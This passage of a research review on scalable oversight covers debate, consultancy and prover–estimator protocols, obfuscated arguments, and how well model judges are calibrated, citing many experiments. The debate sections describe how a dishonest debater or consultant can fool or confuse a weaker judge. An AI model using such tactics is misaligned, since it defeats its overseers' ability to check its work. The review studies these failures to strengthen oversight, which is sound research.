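Experiments with human judges offer better evidence on confidence. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about short stories. The judges had not read the stories and saw only the excerpts the debaters quoted. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

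After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule and gives confident mistakes very low scores. A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped at once would score −1.

| Setting | Judge accuracy | ECE of final verdicts | Average score |
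|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Judges with a human consultant were right 74% of the time, yet they scored worse than if they had always stated 50% confidence. The penalty for length does not explain this. Consultancies averaged four rounds, so the penalty lowered the score by at most 0.2. Without it, the score would still be about −1.04, compared with −1 for always stating 50%. A judge with the same accuracy who always stated 74% would have scored −0.83. The consultant made judges more accurate, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Human debate did better on every measure, although judges in all four settings were overconfident when they stated more than 90%.

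Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had opinions, COVID-19. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease before and after a session with GPT-4o advisers. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

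The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Stating 50% for every claim would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by about 20 points with a consultant and 10 with debaters. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for the false answer to a judge who had started out right, and about half of those judges changed their minds.

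In a third experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), 21 human judges were slightly more confident after debates than after consultancies. Their Brier scores varied more from judge to judge after consultancies, mainly because some judges coped much better than others with a consultant who defended the wrong answer.

A single adviser can make human judges more certain without making them more accurate, and adding an opponent corrects much of this. We don't yet know whether the same is true of model judges. Rahman and colleagues tested them too, but compared them only on accuracy. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was 19 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

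The problem with single advisers probably grows as the advisers improve. Dishonest human consultants fooled Michael and colleagues' judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4, which was poor at deception, fooled them only 13% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger model consultants and became less accurate as a result.

### The critic's first message

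*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment on model judges. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A weaker judge saw the full problem and solution and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution. In debate, a second copy of the proposer's model also examined the solution as a critic, and could agree or disagree with it. No model had to defend a position that contradicted its own assessment, which makes consultancy a fairer baseline than in the older studies.

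They scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. They also recorded how often the judge did any checking of its own in a sample of transcripts where it reached the right verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
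|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained even though it could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself. The latent solver bound does not apply to a judge with this kind of outside evidence. In all three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they did not reject noticeably more correct ones. When verdicts serve as rewards, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it.

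Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges' scores in the successful pairings showed no statistically significant change, and 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same. When they tried a second consultant in place of the critic on two code pairings, it made no clear difference to one judge and made the other worse.

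*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) shows how a critic helps with a programming problem. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest achievable total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, made a table of checks and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program. The judge could already do the arithmetic, but it had not tested that case without the critic.

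Debate worked in the pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, where debate failed, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairings is a small sample. The gain from debate also depends on the prompt. Simpler instructions for the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved its performance under consultancy and cut the gain from debate to 7.3 points.

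Even where a critic's help works, it complicates the judge's self-report. In the successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score on the solution alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but its score with the critic's first message stayed at 0.85. The assisted score in effect reflected the critic's competence. An accurate self-report would therefore have to describe the competence of the pair, and the judge has no obvious way of knowing how good its critic is.

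The study scored verdicts and did not measure the judges' confidence, but in one case a judge rejected a correct objection with high confidence. The critic had pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, rejected the objection after writing a table of checks that included a special case for *n* = 0 that the program did not contain.

### When the advisers agree

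If a judge is too weak to settle a dispute between stronger models, perhaps the models should settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks. On each question, two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the models worked together to find the right answer. On each turn, they looked for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and the judge then read the exchange and chose an answer.

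By themselves, the judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, answered 19.6% of these questions correctly. Their accuracy rose to 49.2% with debate, 57.0% with two independent sets of advice, and 62.1% with disagreement resolution.

Picking between the two experts' answers at random would have been right half the time, so debate gave these judges no ability to choose between them. Disagreement resolution did better than chance, but always siding with the stronger expert would have scored 64.6%, although that requires knowing which expert is stronger. Results also differed between the two pairs of advisers. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 67.6% through discussion, above the better of the two alone, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 56.5%, well below Claude alone.

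The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge can learn from watching experts argue, and misses this when the experts present a settled view.

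A weak judge mostly defers to the experts. The experts ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o mini adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, although roughly four in ten of the shared answers were wrong. A judge that based its confidence on the experts' agreement would be badly overconfident, because agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is.

The study measured the experts' confidence but not the judge's. Each expert rated its confidence as high, medium or low, which Jiang and colleagues converted to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The Brier scores were between 0.07 and 0.14 when an expert kept or adopted the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when it kept or adopted the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues describe the experts as well calibrated in the first group. But an expert that always says "high" scores 0.06 when it is right and 0.56 when it is wrong, and the reported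 scores are not far from these. The experts seem to have been about as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers, so their confidence does little to help the judge tell which answers are right. All of this assumes that both experts are trying to be truthful.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate assumes that if an argument is wrong, an honest opponent can show where. In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe experiments in which this assumption failed. When people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

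Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes and chosen to be very hard to factor. In a slightly tightened version, the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. Together, these two statements would prove the claim. The honest debater can show by a standard test that the number is not prime, so one of the statements must be false, but identifying the false one would require information about the factors that nobody has.

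The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges until there are 1,000 small claims, of which 999 are true. A judge with time to check 50 of them at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one. The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments to compare. Each debater says the other's argument contains a hidden error, and the judge has found no error in the parts it checked.

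A long argument that a number is prime may look suspicious in itself, and Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate. The physics arguments worried them more, because they could find no feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments from the honest ones, which were also long and depended on every step. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

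A judge may not be able to get past its limit by checking every step of an argument written out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a human can follow may be far too long for even the AI to produce. Debate was also meant to make writing out that version unnecessary.

### The reply from prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol changes what the opponent has to do. One model, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The opponent, the *estimator*, only has to give each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of finding the false one. The prover must then choose a claim and mark the estimator's figure as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one that a human can judge directly.

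In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can assign a probability of 50% to each of the two grounds, which is far too little to support the conclusion. To defend the argument, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is too low. It can't do that reliably without knowing where the factor lies, so hiding the flaw from everyone no longer helps. The estimator wins if neither side can find a mistake.

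Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid being beaten on average by a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover does. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 independent steps that must all hold is unstable. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is only 37%. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments that it cannot tell apart from obfuscated ones. The definition of stability is also easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, it caused an error in the main theorem, which the current version, from July 2026, corrects.

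In ordinary debate, a judge faced with an obfuscated argument has to decide whether the argument has a flaw that nobody can point out. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator handles that uncertainty, and the judge only has to answer the small questions at the end. The proofs treat the judge as an oracle whose answers to those questions are the standard of truth. A real judge would still need to know which small questions it can answer, and the theory doesn't address whether it would.

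### What confusion is worth

Letting a judge answer "I cannot settle this" might remove much of a debater's reason to obfuscate. Suppose a debater scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a debater defending a false answer wins 10% of the time when both sides argue clearly. If the judge must pick a side, the dishonest debater can win 50% of the time by confusing the judge so much that it has to guess. Its expected score is then five times what it would get by arguing clearly. If the judge can decline instead, and the dishonest debater scores 0 when it does, the debater does better to argue clearly.

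The benefit of letting a judge decline a case depends on how the debaters are scored. If a declined case counts as a draw worth 0.5, the dishonest debater gains exactly as much from confusing the judge as before. Having the judge report an honest probability does not solve this either. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave its answer. A debater who moves the judge from 10% to 50% improves its score from −3.3 to −1, even though the judge has reported its uncertainty perfectly.

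Someone also has to lose out when the judge can't decide a case. If neither side is rewarded, the honest debater has a strong reason to keep the argument simple, but a debater that is sure to lose can confuse the judge without penalty. If an undecided case counts against whoever proposed the answer, a critic can defeat correct answers by confusing the judge. Prover–estimator debate accepts a limited form of this risk, since the estimator wins whenever nobody can find a flaw. It relies on stable arguments to protect the honest prover. The right choice depends on which mistake is worse. In training, failing to reward a good answer usually does less harm than rewarding a bad one.

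Michael and colleagues hoped that asking judges for their uncertainty would let debates "fail gracefully" when the arguments became too complex to follow. That works only if the judge notices its confusion, and a debater can instead try to make the judge falsely certain. Even in the human debates, where judges did best, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. If a judge had declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 95%, about one in eight of its remaining verdicts would still have been wrong.

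## Do models notice when a task is beyond them?

Whether a model notices its limits depends partly on when someone asks. Before an attempt, the model can base its estimate only on the task itself. During the attempt, it can revise that estimate as it makes progress or gets stuck, and afterwards it can examine the result. An AI judge could likewise estimate whether it can assess a case, revise that estimate as it reads a long record, and state its confidence in the final verdict.

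An estimate made before the attempt is the cheapest to act on, because the operator can send the case elsewhere instead of paying for a hopeless attempt. Later estimates draw on more evidence, but experiments have often found that they are no more accurate.

Most of these experiments tested models on solving tasks, and only a few tested them on judging. The results are still relevant to judges, because if a judge grades by solving the problem itself and can't tell that its solution is wrong, it probably can't tell that its verdict is wrong either. A model that checks its own finished work is also acting as a judge.

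### An encouraging start

The early evidence was hopeful. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, most without the training that turns a language model into an assistant. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They took the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence in the answer. Answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than the model's average answer, and the difference grew with model size. The method needed a few worked examples in the prompt. Without them, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%.

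To measure a model's confidence before it attempts a question, researchers trained an extra output to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so a question the model got right 20 times supplied 20 examples of "I know" and 10 of "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the predictions separated those the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.86. On programming tasks, which were not in the training data, the AUROC was 0.69.

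Some of the paper's other results are more worrying for oversight. When the researchers replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", the largest model avoided that option even when it was right, and giving it worked examples did not fix this. The models were also worse at sorting their own answers into right and wrong than answers from smaller models. Judges face both situations, since sometimes no candidate answer is acceptable and often the judge is closely related to the model it judges.

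### One dollar per task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested newer models on 1,140 practical Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of success on each task, and separately had the models attempt the tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate.

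Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily and AUROC seemed to rise with general ability. The Claude models started from a low base, though, and most had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

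In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues attached money to the estimates. They offered a model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. It could see its earlier contracts and their outcomes. The researchers chose each task so that the model had a 50% chance of solving it, and ran 512 such sequences.

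If half of the contracts are solvable, the average profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model that accepts or declines every contract earns nothing. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. One that accepted 70% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the others would earn 15 cents per contract.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more selective without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and earned roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. But every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half of the time, even when it could see its record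 of failures.

Given these inflated estimates, the models' choices were close to rational. A model that believes it has a 70% chance of success expects to gain 40 cents from a contract, so it should accept. If its real chance is 50%, it gains nothing on average. The finding is useful because it suggests that a model's stated probabilities predict what it does. It also suggests that an overconfident judge with sensible escalation rules would keep cases it should escalate, because it overestimates its chance of judging them correctly.

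### Estimates while the work goes on

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. For each task, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventual success.

As the models learned more about the task, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first raised their AUROC. Their confidence on tasks they would fail then slowly caught up, and AUROC dropped below its starting value. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing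 than at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to oversight. One copy of a model worked on a software task, and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the first copy's chance of success. The 100 tasks came from the harder SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines on average.

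| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate from the finished patch | AUROC before work began | AUROC from the finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The reviewers of finished patches, in effect judges with no reference solution, overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Gemini's average estimate of success before any work began was 99%, so its estimates could barely distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

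The models' confidence dropped as they worked, but by similar amounts on runs that succeeded and runs that failed. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". An operator who stopped every run when confidence fell would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

The drop seems to contradict the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues saw in the Claude Sonnet models, but the prompts may explain the difference. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the task how likely it was to succeed, while Kaddour and colleagues told an observer to consider whether the approach was sound and to look for signs of confusion. If the wording of the question can reverse the trend, average confidence is a poor measure of how the work is going.

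More recent models have the same problem. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success at tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 succeeded at 73% of tasks and overestimated its success rate by 13 points. Two models with 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded at 55% and 42% and overestimated by 22 and 38 points. These figures imply average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%, which vary much less than the actual success rates. On the harder benchmark, all three models lowered their predictions, but by less than their performance fell.

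On one task, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates of its success differed widely before and after its attempts. It first predicted an 18% chance of success, which was reasonably low but still too high, as it solved the task in only 1 of 32 attempts. When it later judged those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes.

Suvarna and colleagues also tested all three models as judges. For each task, a model read 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and picked the one most likely to have succeeded. On the easier benchmark, picking at random would have been right 42% of the time. Perfect judging would have reached only 85%, because some tasks had no successful attempt. GLM-5.2 reached 65%, and the small models reached 54% and 55%. The model with the best-calibrated predictions was also the best judge. However, GLM-5.2 was the most capable of the three at everything, so the result does not show that knowing its own limits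 as a solver makes a model a better judge.

### How confident are judges in their verdicts?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured judges' confidence directly. They gave 14 models the 350 answer pairs in JudgeBench, each with one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong, and asked which was correct and how confident the model was. The last column of the table adds each judge's ECE to its accuracy. This sum equals the judge's average confidence if the judge is overconfident at every confidence level, as most of these were at the levels that mattered. Otherwise, its average confidence is lower than the sum.

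| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 89% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 95% |

For 11 of the 14 judges, the sum falls between 85% and 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%. Most judges seem to have been about 90% confident however accurate they were. The strong judges had a lower ECE mainly because they were right more often, which left a smaller gap between their accuracy and their confidence.

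The Brier scores support the same conclusion. A judge that always states its average accuracy *a* as its confidence gets a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's actual score was worse, at 0.40. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 did better than they would have by always stating their average accuracy.

The study may exaggerate the problem for the weakest judges. Guessing at random between two answers would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 20% suggests a stricter rule than one verdict per pair, such as counting a judge as wrong if it changes its verdict when the answers swap places. A judge could then be honestly confident in each verdict and still score badly. This would not explain the results for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy was well above 50%.

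Few other studies test judges' confidence. One is *ConfProBench* (2025), a benchmark of judges' confidence in individual steps of reasoning about text and images.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests models on legal questions where the candidate answers may all be wrong. Each item contains a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case. The model picks what the earlier case held from five statements, or a sixth option saying that none of them applies. In 31% of the items, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case.

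In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna chose one of the holdings in 60% of the items where none was correct. Its average confidence in those wrong choices was 0.91, and its expected calibration error over the whole pilot was 0.29. Kadavath and colleagues found the same weakness in 2022 in a model several generations older. A judge with this weakness would confidently reward one of the answers in a pairwise comparison even when both were bad.

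GPT-6 Luna is not unusual. In the main study, where language models answered without stating a confidence, six language models wrongly chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. Demir ran almost all of them with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so they might do better with more reasoning. Four *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, wrongly chose one in 30% to 61% of the items. The most cautious of these models, Jev, also declined 26% of the items that did contain the right holding.

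### What training rewards

The best-known explanation for overconfidence is that training and testing reward guesses. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a random guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Demir, argued that such scoring keeps models producing confident falsehoods. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) makes the same argument about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where hedging and confident mistakes both earn nothing, so guessing can't lower a model's reward.

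This argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it does not by itself explain a stated confidence of 0.91, because a reward for correct answers is the same whether the model adds "91%" or "40%". Perhaps training instils a general habit of sounding certain, and the reward doesn't correct it unless developers also score the stated confidence. Moran and Whiting have some evidence for this. Models that were more confident than others on one benchmark tended to be more confident on another, with a typical correlation of about 0.5.

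*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about training. It is a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The main measure is how often a model declines to give a definite answer when it should.

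Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so the main difference was the added reasoning training. The reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average. They got worse at declining even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects of their training, while their accuracy on answerable questions improved. They often invented the missing information.

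The researchers also examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Training on example answers and human preferences made the models better at declining in most situations, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made them worse. This fits the argument about rewards. However, the researchers used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify which responses counted as declining, and its labels matched human labels only 88% of the time.

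Letting one of the reasoning models think longer did not make it decline unanswerable questions more often either. When the researchers raised its thinking limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, its accuracy rose, but on one set of problems it declined unanswerable questions less often. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Other experiments found that reasoning helps. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 200 four-option questions and give a probability that each answer was right. GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. The results may differ from those of *AbstentionBench* because models in *ConfidenceBench* were asked for a probability, while those in *AbstentionBench* had to express doubt unprompted. A model trained to finish with a definite answer may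 not express doubt unless asked.

### Doubt that does not reach the answer

Reasoning models often express doubt while working through a problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning than in their final answers, which were still usually definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

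Moran and Whiting asked a model 20 times whether it could answer a question and used the share of "yes" replies to predict whether it would succeed. They also trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its own confidence, such as the number of hedging words. On three of six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own replies. For Gemini Flash on legal questions, the replies had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than chance, while the classifier reached 0.79. The classifier had the advantage of learning from questions with known outcomes, but the model's text still contained clues to its success that its yes-or-no replies did not reflect.

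These results make the problem look more tractable, because a judge can be taught to report that a case is too hard only if it has some internal sign of this. If the sign exists but doesn't affect the final verdict, better questions or training might lead the judge to report it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, although they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

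### Polished work looks right

A judge faces a difficulty that a solver does not, because it sees someone else's finished answer. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer on how the patch looks. In one task, a model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any work began, it put the chance of success at 45% because it was not sure of the exact name of the setting it would need. After reading a tidy patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, although the patch failed.

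As the table above shows, all three models were better at telling success from failure before the work began than when they reviewed the patch. The differences are small, and with only 100 tasks, each could be due to chance, so they are at most weak evidence.

The researchers then told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line fix that added a field to a list. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the code further, correctly found that a later step would still drop the field, and gave 25%. On average, the instruction cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

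For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates on working patches (by 11 points) almost as much as on broken ones (12 points), so the estimates became lower overall but no better at distinguishing the two. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on broken ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Neither difference was statistically significant, though both suggest improvement.

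Favoring their own work does not explain the reviewers' overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident about every model's patches.

### A shared sense of difficulty

A model's low estimate of its chance of success may reflect how hard the question looks in general rather than the model's own abilities. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other model's.

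Moran and Whiting tested the idea on 20 models and six benchmarks, without training the models to make predictions, and found almost no self-knowledge of this kind. They compared models on questions where one said it could answer and another said it could not. If models knew their own strengths, the confident one should usually do better. On factual questions, the relationship between confidence and success was barely above zero (0.037 on a scale from −1 to 1), and it disappeared when the two models were about equally accurate overall. The average opinion of all the models predicted a given model's success at least about as well as that model's own 20 replies, and usually better.

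The shared sense of difficulty was not very accurate either. On factual questions, its correlation with actual difficulty was 0.59, but only 0.23 when the researchers excluded questions on which nearly all models agreed. It can be badly misleading. In an example from Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance on the same task, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

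A panel of judges would have the same weakness. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted success or failure before starting each task. All three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Mathematics seemed to be an exception in Moran and Whiting's data, because differences in confidence did predict which model would do better. But reasoning models were often solving the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. Operators don't need this distinction, because a warning that a case is too hard is just as useful if the judge produces it by attempting the case, though this takes more computation. The method fails when the judge reaches a wrong solution and treats it as correct.

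### Signs of improvement

The results for Claude models are the best evidence that the problem is shrinking. Barkan and colleagues saw overconfidence fall across the family on programming tasks, and *ConfidenceBench* shows a similar trend on other questions. Part of the trend reflects better answers, since a model that is usually right is penalized less for being confident. To account for this, the last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its average accuracy every time.

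| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |

Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored slightly better by giving 58% as its confidence on every question. Claude Opus 4.6 scored much better than it would have by always giving 76%, so its confidence was useful for judging which answers to trust. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a nearly identical score of 0.105.

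Newer models do not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, had the worst score (0.367), well behind Google's previous generation. It is a small model, and in each family, the larger model of a given generation did better.

The questions may also have made limits unusually easy to spot. A quarter of them asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Another quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known text. A model can score well by recognizing these types of question and lowering its confidence. A subtly wrong proof or a neat but broken patch contains no such cue. Claude Opus 4.5's ECE was 0.14 on *ConfidenceBench* but 0.37 when it reviewed patches for Kaddour and colleagues.

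## How can a judge's uncertainty be measured?

The simplest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask it for a number. Researchers have also tried to infer confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, whether the verdict changes when it judges the same case again, its written reasoning, and its internal computation.

| Method | Model calls per verdict | Other requirements |
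|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | 1 | None |
| Read the verdict's token probabilities | 1 | A provider that reveals them |
| Repeat the judgment and count votes | Usually 5 to 10 | Some randomness between runs |
| Swap the order of the answers | 2 | Two answers to compare |
| Analyse the written reasoning | 1 | Visible reasoning and some verdicts labelled right or wrong |
| Train a probe on internal activations | 1 or 2 | Access to the model's internals and some labelled cases |

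### Asking for a number

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested stated confidence at Khan Academy, an education nonprofit. Small models read conversations between students and a chatbot and made 2,100 decisions about whether a student had shown understanding of a mathematical idea. Three experts had judged each case, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. After giving a verdict, the model stated the probability that the verdict was correct, from 0 to 100.

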